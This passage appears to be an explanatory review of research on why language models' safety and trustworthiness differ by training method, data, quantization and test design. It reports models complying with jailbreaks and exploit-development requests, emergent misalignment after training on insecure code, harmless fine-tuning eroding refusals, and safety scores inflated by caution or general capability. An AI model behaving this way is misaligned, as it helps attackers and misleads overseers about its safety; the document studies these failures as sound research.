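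The study's summary chart makes the overall decline look more uniform than it is. It compares reasoning and instruction-tuned models on six properties, but takes the results for toxicity, ethics, privacy and factual questions from the SFT models, stereotyping from the GRPO models and safety from the distilled ones, so no single model has the profile shown. For example, the chart shows privacy falling from 77.6 to 17.3, but the distilled models would have shown a rise to 94.9 on the same test.

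### Does drift predict damage?

Kini and colleagues suggest that trustworthiness declines when training moves a model far from its instruction-tuned version. They measure this drift with KL divergence, which PPO uses as a penalty:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,\big(\ln P(y\mid x)-\ln Q(y\mid x)\big)$$

$P$ is the reasoning model and $Q$ the instruction-tuned one. The sum runs over every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is too many to check. The researchers instead sampled responses from the reasoning model, calculated the probability of each response under both models, and averaged the difference between the two log probabilities over responses and prompts. The result is large if the reasoning model often writes responses that the instruction-tuned model would almost never write.

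They measured it only at 1.5B. The last column is the rise in toxicity under the neutral instruction:

| | Drift, ethics questions | Drift, factual questions | Drift, toxicity prompts | Rise in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 410 | 294 | 474 | 28.4 |
| GRPO | 19 | 8 | 346 | 11.7 |
| Distillation | 27 | 12 | 357 | 11.4 |

Distillation caused slightly more drift than GRPO on toxicity prompts (357 against 346), and among the 1.5B models the two methods raised toxicity by almost the same amount. The distilled group's average toxicity was far lower than the GRPO group's (20.28% against 31.37%), which seems to contradict the theory only because the averages mix model sizes. They include models of up to 14 billion parameters, for which nobody measured drift.

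Passing this test is only weak evidence for the theory, because three models are too few to establish a relationship and one of them is derived from another. The stereotyping results also fit the theory less well. The SFT model drifted furthest on every kind of prompt tested, but under the neutral instruction it was no more prone to stereotypes than before, while the other two were more than twice as prone. Drift wasn't measured on the stereotyping prompts themselves, and the models might have ranked differently there.

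There is also a limit to what such a measure could show. KL divergence has no term for better or worse. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmful requests, and that there is one possible refusal and one possible harmful answer. If further training raises the refusal rate to 90%, the drift is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

If training lowers the rate to 10% instead, the two terms swap places and the drift is again 0.37, even though one of these models is much safer than the original and the other is much more dangerous. Ordinary instruction tuning also causes drift. On the same toxicity prompts, Kini and colleagues measured a drift of 23 between the Qwen2.5 1.5B base model and its instruction-tuned version.

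Reasoning adds another complication, since the model writes a chain of reasoning $z$ before its answer $y$. The total drift divides into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,Q(z,y\mid x)\big)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,Q(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,Q(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part compares the reasoning, and the second compares the answers that follow from it. A model could reach the same answers as before and still show enormous drift because it now writes a page of reasoning first. Drift also grows with length, so an average difference of 0.3 per token adds up to 30 over 100 tokens and 450 over 1,500. High drift is therefore a reason to retest a model, but it can't replace the test.

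### Why some reasoning models are among the safest

Reasoning training doesn't have to make a model unsafe. The three safest open models in the Huawei study were all reasoning models. But the distilled DeepSeek models were generally less safe than the models DeepSeek had started from. Distillation did make Qwen3 8B and the Qwen2.5 32B base model more resistant to one kind of attack, but it raised the success rate of the same kind of attack against a 70B Llama chat model from 7.9% to 58.6% on one dataset.

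Part of the disagreement with Kini and colleagues comes from what each study counts. The Huawei researchers counted harmful reasoning as well as harmful answers, whereas Kini and colleagues judged only final answers. The Huawei results for four models that can reason or answer directly show how much this matters. These are the percentages of unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench, without the study's additional attacks:

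| | Answering directly | With reasoning, answer only | With reasoning, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 9.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |

Reasoning seems to increase unsafe behaviour by 7 points on average, but by just 1.5 points when only final answers are counted. Some models produce harmful content in their reasoning but then refuse in the final answer. With reasoning, unsafe final answers nearly doubled in Qwen3 32B but became less common in GLM-4.5-Air.

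Reasoning helped more clearly against the strongest attack. Under that attack, Gpt-oss-120b responded unsafely to prompts from one dataset 35.2% of the time when it answered quickly, but never when it reasoned at length. Li and colleagues think that reasoning lets a model detect that its response has started badly and change course. If so, the benefit depends on whether the model has learned to detect a bad start, which training on mathematics alone seems unlikely to teach.

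### Can safety data make the difference?

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested several of the distilled DeepSeek models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The share of safe answers rose with size, from 14% at 1.5B to 36% at 7B, 68% at 14B and 72% at 32B. The Huawei study found the opposite trend in this family, but it ranked models by their worst results under attack, while Peng, Chen and colleagues used the requests without any attack.

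The training recipe mattered more than size. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model one-eighth the size of the largest distilled model, gave safe answers 95% of the time.

To find out whether safety training could repair the distilled models, Peng and colleagues took the Llama 8B and Qwen 14B versions and trained them on 5,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 were harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 were mathematics problems. They trained one copy with SFT and another with DAPO, an improved form of GRPO. A third copy used their own method, RECAP. It starts some of the training responses with flawed reasoning, either unsafe or too cautious, and rewards the model for recovering from it. Higher scores are better throughout:

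| | Safe answers, 8B | Safe answers, 14B | Helpful on harmless requests, 8B | Helpful on harmless requests, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 57.8 | 68.7 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 99.0 | 78.0 | 96.8 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 99.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 |

Each copy of a model started from the same weights and learned from the same prompts, so this is one of the few comparisons that separate the training method from the data. Reinforcement learning did far better than SFT on safety at both sizes. At 8B, ordinary DAPO also made the model less helpful with harmless requests, but RECAP did not. All three methods slightly raised scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

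The experiment shows that safety data can fix an unsafe reasoning model, but not whether a lack of safety data made the model unsafe in the first place. Testing this would require repeating the original distillation with and without safety examples. The Olmo 3 results suggest that it may have, since the developers included safety examples and the Think version ended up far safer than the base model, though less safe than the Instruct version.

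Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere either. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which did so well on StrongREJECT, is one of the two 4B reasoning models that Kini and colleagues tested. Its toxicity score in their tests was 35.7, about four times that of the instruction-tuned 4B model. A model can be excellent at refusing harmful requests and still continue a toxic sentence opening in the same tone.

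### Harmless data can weaken safety

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and co-authors found that a model's safety training may not survive fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples, even when the person doing the fine-tuning has no bad intentions. Researchers have since studied whether fine-tuning on reasoning data has the same effect.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 Instruct models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. A keyword search flagged only 146 examples, nearly all of them for mentioning the poison ricin in a scientific context. The researchers then tested the models on 300 harmful requests, on SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions about safety) and on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions:

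| | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled harmful requests (%) | 10.0 | 20.3 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| SafetyBench (%) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| GPQA (%) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 35.7 |

The number of harmful requests the models fulfilled roughly doubled, from 30 to 61 at 3B and from 40 to 76 at 7B. The models barely improved at reasoning, and their competition mathematics scores changed little compared with how much those scores vary between runs.

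Other models did not show the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues looked for what they call reasoning-induced misalignment, in which safety gets worse while reasoning stays the same or improves. They did not find it in two training runs with Qwen2.5 14B, in Gemma 3 4B or in Ministral 3 3B. They also did not find it when they trained Qwen2.5 3B on a different set of mathematical solutions.

Safety may still have been harmed in some of those cases, because the definition excludes models that became worse at both safety and reasoning. Gemma 3's safety results were mixed and its mathematics scores fell. Ministral 3 became much worse at reasoning but did not fulfil more harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data is clearly a risk, but neither model size nor the subject of the data is enough to predict when it will do damage. Within Qwen2.5, the increase in harmful answers was slightly larger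 at 7B than at 3B, but the effect as defined was absent at 14B.

### How learning to reason can change refusals

To explain the loss of safety, Zhu and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity. Much as in activation steering, they found a safety direction by comparing average activity during refusals with that during harmful answers. A second direction separated correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers, the two directions were slightly opposed, so a change that improved reasoning would tend to move the model a little away from refusing.

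They measured this movement at each layer $\ell$ as

$$d_\ell=(h_{\text{after},\ell}-h_{\text{before},\ell})\cdot\hat{s}_\ell$$

where $h$ is the model's internal activity on a harmful request and $\hat{s}_\ell$ is the safety direction, scaled to length one. A negative value means that fine-tuning moved the model away from refusing. Requests with larger shifts away from refusal also tended to show larger losses of safety, with a Spearman correlation of 0.475 at 3B and 0.277 at 7B.

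The evidence for this explanation is stronger at 7B than at 3B. In the layers most involved in safety decisions, the average movement was −7.08 in the 7B model but close to zero in the 3B model, because some of its layers moved one way and some the other. The direction of change during reasoning training also overlapped little with the safety direction (a cosine of about −0.13, where −1 would mean exact opposites), so most of that change is unrelated to the safety direction.

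Using the fine-tuned models' internal activity, simple classifiers could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, but classifiers could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still distinguish harmful requests but no longer refuse on that basis. Researchers have found a similar gap between models' internal information and their behaviour in tests of truthfulness.

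If movement along the safety direction causes the damage, preventing it should keep the model safe. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}d_\ell^{\,2}$$

$M$ is the set of protected layers and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. After fine-tuning with this penalty, the 3B model fulfilled 10.0% of harmful requests, the same as before fine-tuning, and the 7B model fulfilled 11.3%, slightly fewer than before. The first attempt on the 3B model penalized changes in only seven layers, but later layers changed instead. Safety recovered when a second attempt covered 14 layers.

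This weakens the idea that a reasoning model needs safety examples throughout its training, because the penalty required none in the training data. It needed only a fixed set of refusals and harmful answers to find the safety direction. But the protected models gained little from fine-tuning, which makes the penalty harder to recommend. After fine-tuning, their GPQA scores were 3.8 points lower at 3B and 2.0 lower at 7B, and only the 7B model improved noticeably in competition mathematics.

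### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training on bad examples can also affect a model's behavior far outside the subject of those examples. Zhu and colleagues contrast their results with those of Jan Betley and co-authors, who trained models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody had trained the models to misbehave in general.

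Someone checking a dataset for harmful content might catch insecure code, but would find almost nothing to remove from the worked solutions that weakened the Qwen2.5 models.

It isn't clear whether emergent misalignment should grow with model size. A larger model might more quickly infer a general lesson, such as "act against the user's interests", from examples of one bad coding habit, but it might also be better at keeping that habit confined to code. Zhu and colleagues trained the three sizes of Qwen2.5 on harmless examples, so their results can't answer this question. A proper test would train several sizes of one model family on the same narrow, flawed examples and then measure their behaviour on unrelated subjects.

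### Compression

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely, without changing the number of parameters. A 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on many ordinary laptops. Both versions have 7 billion parameters and the same training history, so neither parameter count nor alignment method distinguishes them.

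In the simplest form, a parameter $w$ is rounded to the nearest of $2^b$ evenly spaced values, where $b$ is the number of bits:

$$\hat{w}=w_{\min}+s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^b-1}$$

Here $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest parameters in the set, and $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values. If the parameters run from −1 to 1, the gap is about 0.008 at 8 bits and 0.133 at 4 bits. A parameter of 0.30 is rounded to 0.333 at 4 bits. The largest possible rounding error is half the gap, so it is 17 times larger at 4 bits than at 8.

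Small errors should matter most where a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply. Suppose rounding lowers the log-odds of refusing a request by 1. A refusal rate of 95% would fall to 87%, while a rate of 60% would fall to 36%. A test that uses only blatantly harmful requests could therefore miss a change that is clear on borderline ones.

Rounding a model's weights doesn't train it on new examples, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour harmful answers over refusals. It could make some responses safer and others less safe. For example, out of 100 harmful requests, a compressed model might answer ten that the original refused and refuse eight that the original answered. Its refusal rate would fall by only 2 percentage points, even though 18 of its decisions had changed.

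The size of these effects in real models has to be measured, and Kini and colleagues did not test any quantized copies. The fairest test would be to give the original and compressed versions the same prompts, including borderline and harmless requests, and compare their answers one by one.

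## Why do models of the same size and alignment method differ?

Further training and compression can change how copies of one model behave. Models from different developers can differ even more in behavior, including those with the same parameter count and similar alignment labels.

### Six models with about 7 billion parameters

In 2023, Wang and colleagues ran the DecodingTrust tests on six open models of almost the same size, about 7 billion parameters. All scores are out of 100 and higher is better, so the toxicity column is 100 minus the expected maximum toxicity in percent. "Misleading examples" refers to prompts whose worked examples could lead a model to answer wrongly.

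| | Toxicity | Bias | Altered text | Unfamiliar input | Misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 80.0 | 97.6 | 51.0 | 75.7 | 55.5 |
| Vicuna | 28.0 | 81.0 | 52.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |
| Alpaca | 22.0 | 43.0 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| MPT | 40.0 | 84.6 | 46.2 | 64.3 | 58.3 |
| Falcon | 39.0 | 87.0 | 44.0 | 51.5 | 34.0 |
| RedPajama Instruct | 18.0 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 58.5 |

Size can't explain a gap of 62 points in toxicity or 55 points in bias. Alignment method doesn't explain much either. Vicuna and Alpaca both started from Meta's first Llama 7B and went through SFT, yet Vicuna scored 81 on bias and Alpaca 43. The main known difference between them is the example answers they learned from. MPT and Falcon may have had no post-training, since Wang and colleagues list them under the names of base models, but they were less toxic than every other model except Llama 2 Chat.

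The toxicity gap between Llama 2 Chat and the other models appears mainly when the prompt is toxic or hostile. After mild sentence openings and an ordinary system prompt, five of the models scored between 72 and 86, and RedPajama scored 54. Toxic openings lowered Llama 2 Chat's score only to 75 but lowered the others' to between 21 and 33. A hostile system prompt had a similar effect even when the openings were mild. Vicuna's score dropped from 75 to 10 and Falcon's from 72 to 51, while Llama 2 Chat's fell by less than 5 points.

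Llama 2 Chat's lead on unfamiliar input comes more from caution than from skill. One of the four parts of that score consists of questions about recent events, and models get full credit for declining to answer them. Llama 2 Chat scored 99.8 on this part, while MPT, the runner-up overall, scored 62.9. That difference accounts for 9 of the 11 points between them. On text in unusual styles, Alpaca and RedPajama did slightly better than Llama 2 Chat.

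Llama 2 Chat's score of 51.0 in the column for altered text seems to be an error. The other five models' scores are averages of three tasks, and Llama 2 Chat's scores on those tasks (31.8, 43.1 and 39.9) average about 38. The corrected figure would move it from second place to last. Models with similar averages can also have different strengths. Falcon judged 74% of altered film reviews correctly, but only 16% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing among the three options would have scored 33%, so Falcon probably often failed to give a valid answer.

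Wang and colleagues credit Llama 2's results on toxicity, bias, privacy and fairness to its developers' work on those properties. That is plausible, but comparing finished models can't show which part of the work mattered.

### What the preference data reward

"RLHF" is the name of a procedure, and the same procedure can train a model towards opposite behaviour. Suppose labellers compare refusals with full answers to one kind of borderline request, and prefer the refusal a share $q$ of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when the refusal's lead in reward, $\Delta$, satisfies $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, which gives

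$$\Delta=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

As with the reward bonus for agreeing with users, this lead multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}}=\text{odds}_{\text{before}}\times\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose two developers start from the same 7B model, which refuses half of these requests, and both use RLHF with $\beta=0.5$. If the first developer's labellers prefer the refusal 80% of the time, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of $4^2=16$, and the trained model refuses 94% of the requests. If the second developer's labellers prefer the answer 80% of the time, the trained model refuses 6%. Both models would be correctly described as 7B models aligned with RLHF.

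Real training is less tidy, since a model generalises from one kind of request to another and training rarely reaches the best solution. But the developers' choices are still visible in the results. For example, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share their base models but differ in safety.

A label can also leave out a whole safety programme. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from two teachers, one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other with SFT and reinforcement learning on data about the principles the model should follow. The developers combined the two through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teachers give them. "SFT and RL" accurately describes how the second teacher was trained, but it would equally describe a model trained only on mathematics. The developers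 also removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, which a post-training label would not cover.

### Filtering and rewriting the pretraining text

Two models with identical post-training can still differ because they were pretrained on different text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained the models on different versions of it. All the models then had nearly the same instruction tuning, including safety examples.

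Before instruction tuning, hostile prompts succeeded 44% of the time against a model with ordinary pretraining and 11% of the time against one with the full set of changes. After instruction tuning, the models looked similar, and Maini and colleagues describe the attack success rates as near zero. The difference returned when they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a harmless set of school math problems. The ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, which implies that it had been closer to 10% than to zero.

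The team used the rate after this harmless fine-tuning to compare different versions of the pretraining data. From the third row on, each version adds to the one above it:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Plus moderately harmful text, rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
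| Plus "moral education" texts | 20.0% |
| Plus tags marking harmful passages | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. They didn't test that explanation separately, and filtering also removed much of the web's ordinary variety, which may have weakened the model in other ways.

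The rate fell by 10 points with rewriting, 8.5 with refusals and 5 with moral education. The paper nonetheless says that moral education brought the largest gain, perhaps because the lowest rate in that experiment came after it. The order also matters, because the last change has less left to improve. A special search method can also use the tags to steer the model away from text likely to trigger one, so the last row may reflect a change in how the model writes as well as in what it read. Adding tags only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%.

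The middle result is worrying for someone choosing between finished models. Two chat models of the same size and with nearly the same post-training could pass the same safety tests, then behave very differently after a user fine-tunes them on schoolwork.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

A second experiment seems to contradict the case for cleaner data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that losing it couldn't explain a change in toxicity, and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

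The best amount was about 10%. These are average toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts, where lower is better:

| | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Toxic pretraining text made the base model more toxic but every detoxified version less toxic. DPO reduced toxicity by about 2.5 points in the model with clean pretraining text and 22 points in the model with toxic pretraining text, although the method and preference data were the same. SFT ended at nearly the same score in both. On RealToxicityPrompts, the DPO versions had toxicity scores of 29.7 with clean text and 13.0 with added 4chan text. How much DPO reduces toxicity therefore depends on the base model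 as well as on DPO itself.

Li and colleagues explain the result through the way a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions in its internal activity, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are directions of length one. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with, say, informal speech, then pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from informality. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, rare concepts were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of a rare concept reduced its entanglement. By this reasoning, a model that has seen little toxic text stores toxicity in a muddle with other things, and training can't remove it cleanly.

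The language models provide weaker evidence than the tiny model. Simple classifiers detected toxicity in the internal activity of the model with 25% 4chan text about 1 percentage point more accurately, on average, than in that of the clean model. With weak steering, the 10% model was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and its prediction of ordinary web text was damaged less. This also fits the explanation. But strong steering damaged the 10% model about twice as much as the clean one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its concept of toxicity were cleanly separated.

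Li and colleagues also tested an automated attack with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. The difference of 15 requests could easily be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both.

In both experiments, simply deleting harmful text was a poor strategy, but the teams used different alternatives. Maini and colleagues rewrote or tagged the text, while Li and colleagues left it raw. The teams also measured different outcomes. One counted the harmful requests that models fulfilled after harmless fine-tuning, and the other scored the toxicity of continuations with no later fine-tuning, so the 4chan models might lose their advantage once a user trains them further. Both experiments used very small models trained on far less text than current ones, so the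 10% figure can't be assumed to suit a larger model.

Safe pretraining text may not be enough by itself, however. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can still combine harmless pieces of knowledge into unsafe behaviour. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety into the text at regular intervals, so that the model learns to assess content as well as reproduce it.

### When a model learns to tell the difference

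Earlier work shows that pretraining starts to matter at an early stage. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 360 checkpoints from the pretraining of one 7B model, Amber. At each checkpoint, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to distinguish true from false statements, toxic from harmless ones, and stereotyped from unstereotyped ones. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

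Qian and colleagues also took a steering direction for truthfulness from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and applied it to Amber's finished chat model. This raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 37% to 68%, while a direction taken from the chat model itself raised it to 66%. The model therefore represented the distinction between true and false long before post-training, and the chat model was not making full use of it after SFT.

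Post-training may thus partly determine which of a model's existing distinctions affect its answers. But the study followed a single model, so it can't show that differences in pretraining explain the gaps between models. The robustness result shows only that Amber's internal activity can be used to detect when someone has changed the case of 5% of the letters in a sentence, not that Amber answers well despite the change.

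### The largest open models of 2026

Any safety benefit from size should be easiest to see in the largest models. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), 400 times as many as the models in the 2023 comparison. A week later, two government bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits (programs that use a security flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

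More detail is available for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released a month earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. The results differ by type of request:

| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, with or without a public jailbreak |
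| 10 exploit-development tasks with tools | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, many more than US models |
| Hidden commands in emails, calendars and documents | No public attack succeeded |
| Attacks that adapt to the model | Held out longer than other open models, less long than closed US ones |

GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking when the request stated a malicious purpose, but did the related technical work when the request didn't. This pattern could come from training mainly on openly harmful questions, or from a deliberate decision to permit security research, which uses many of the same techniques as hacking. The developer, Z.ai, published no safeguard results of its own, so its priorities are hard to judge from outside.

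Some of the difference in biology answers between GLM-5.2 and the closed US models may come from filters rather than training. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the published weights, but it tested the US models as the public receives them, with any extra filters their developers had added. The test still reflects what a user gets, because someone who downloads a model doesn't receive the developer's filters with it. Users can also remove an open model's refusals by editing its weights, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

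Developers can also differ in what they want a model to say about politics. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Its answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The weights were identical, so neither size nor alignment method can explain the difference between languages. Post-training may have taught the model to answer politically sensitive questions differently in Chinese, or the model may have learned the official view from Chinese pretraining text. CAISI's test covers only one government's talking points, so it can't show whether American models lean towards another's.

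There is less official evidence on other large models. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) says that there are almost no dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the comparison itself, so the study is a poor substitute for an official evaluation. An opinion article in Just Security cites a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The article argues for restrictions on Chinese AI, and its example covers only one of several DeepSeek models.

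### Does a later release date help?

Newer developers can learn from published failures and download safety datasets that earlier teams had to make themselves. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which Maini and colleagues used for instruction tuning, did not exist when Meta trained Llama 2.

But a release date only limits what a developer could have used. All six models in the 7B comparison came out within about five months of each other in 2023, so several years of progress can't explain the differences in their scores. Llama 2 Chat was the newest and had the best results on toxicity and bias, but it also had the most safety training, and we can't tell from one model which of the two explains its results. Among the 2026 models, Kimi K3 is a month newer than GLM-5.2, and neither refused to help develop exploits.

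## How much do the results depend on the test?

A model's rank can also depend on who tests it. In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models with requests for antisemitic and dangerous content. Leaving aside one outlier, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma 3 scored lowest, with 57. But Çetin and colleagues named Gemma among the best-behaved families, and Li and colleagues at Huawei ranked Gemma 3 among the three safest.

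### Why Gemma came both first and last

Part of the conflict comes from the version. The two Gemma models at the top of *OpenEthics* belong to Gemma 2, while ADL's lowest score belongs to Gemma 3. Çetin and colleagues tested Gemma 3 as well, and it did worse than Phi-4. These are percentages for English prompts:

| | Overall | Safety | Reliability | Refusals of safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
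| Gemma 2 27B | 85.3 | 98.7 | 58.8 | 87.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.2 | 99.5 | 56.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.7 | 96.8 | 47.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.3 | 96.3 | 48.8 | 70.0 |

Both tests therefore favour Phi-4 over Gemma 3, but by very different margins. Phi-4 leads Gemma 3 27B by 6 points overall but only 3 on safety. Two thirds of the overall lead comes from questions about facts and logic, which ADL's score doesn't cover.

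ADL used ten prompts, on subjects such as Holocaust denial and explosives, and ran each one ten times per model. It then combined three rates into a "guardrail score":

$$\text{score}=w_R\,R+w_E\,(1-E)+(1-w_R-w_E)(1-H)$$

$R$ is the share of responses that are refusals, $E$ is the share that ADL calls evasive and $H$ is the share with harmful content. The weights $w_R$ and $w_E$ varied between prompts. ADL found all three kinds of response by searching for typical words and phrases, with some human review. It counted wording such as "for educational purposes only" as evasion.

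A model can lose many points under this formula without writing anything harmful. With equal weights, a model that never refused, added such a disclaimer to 24% of its responses and wrote nothing harmful would score (0 + 0.76 + 1) / 3, or 59 out of 100. The Gemma models' average evasion rate was 24%, compared with 11% for the Phi models, and they refused less often than any other family. But style can't fully explain Gemma's score, because Gemma also tied with Qwen for the highest rate of harmful content.

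The word search could also flag a good answer, such as one that rejects a stereotype as racist, because ADL's list of harmful words includes "racist". The judge in *OpenEthics* accepted harmless answers as well as refusals. Gemma 3 27B refused only 16% of the prompts about bias and offensive content, yet 97% of its answers passed.

The conflict with the Huawei ranking is harder to resolve. Li and colleagues didn't test Phi-4, so their results can't contradict its lead. But they found Gemma 3 safer than Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, while the Gemma models had the lowest average score of any family in ADL's test. Their judge checked only for harmful content, so it didn't penalize disclaimers. They also ranked models by each model's worst results under attack, and a model can resist a strong attack relatively well but still answer a plain request that it should refuse.

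### Scores that follow general ability

A safety test can show a link with size simply because larger models are better at most tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check for this. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put them in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test. After rescaling each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If $v_j$ is the weight of test $j$, model $i$ has the capability score

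$$c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j$$

The capability score, a single number for each model, captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. The last step was to calculate the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on a safety test.

Larger models tend to be more capable, but not always. Llama 3's capability scores were 1.10 at 8B and 4.58 at 70B, but Falcon 40B scored 0.54, less than Mistral 7B (0.72). Ren and colleagues therefore also compared safety scores with training computation, which they estimated for some models as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

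For two popular tests of how well models match human preferences, the correlations were high:

| | With capability | With training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and the team counted any correlation below 40% as low. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report its higher MT-Bench score as better alignment without doing any safety work, which the paper calls safetywashing.

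A high correlation between trustworthiness scores and general ability doesn't prove that a test measures only ability, since developers with more money may both build more capable models and do more safety training. A test whose scores rise with ability can still be useful, because someone who wants correct answers benefits from a knowledgeable model, whatever the reason for its knowledge.

Some newer tests don't follow ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour when they act as agents, found only a weak correlation with their Chatbot Arena ratings. Even within one test, the link can depend on how researchers turn the answers into a score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four tests of agent safety. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each one safe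 or unsafe. These are the correlations across 20 models between three R-Judge scores and MMLU, the broad test of knowledge:

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| F1, based on the "unsafe" labels | 0.76 |
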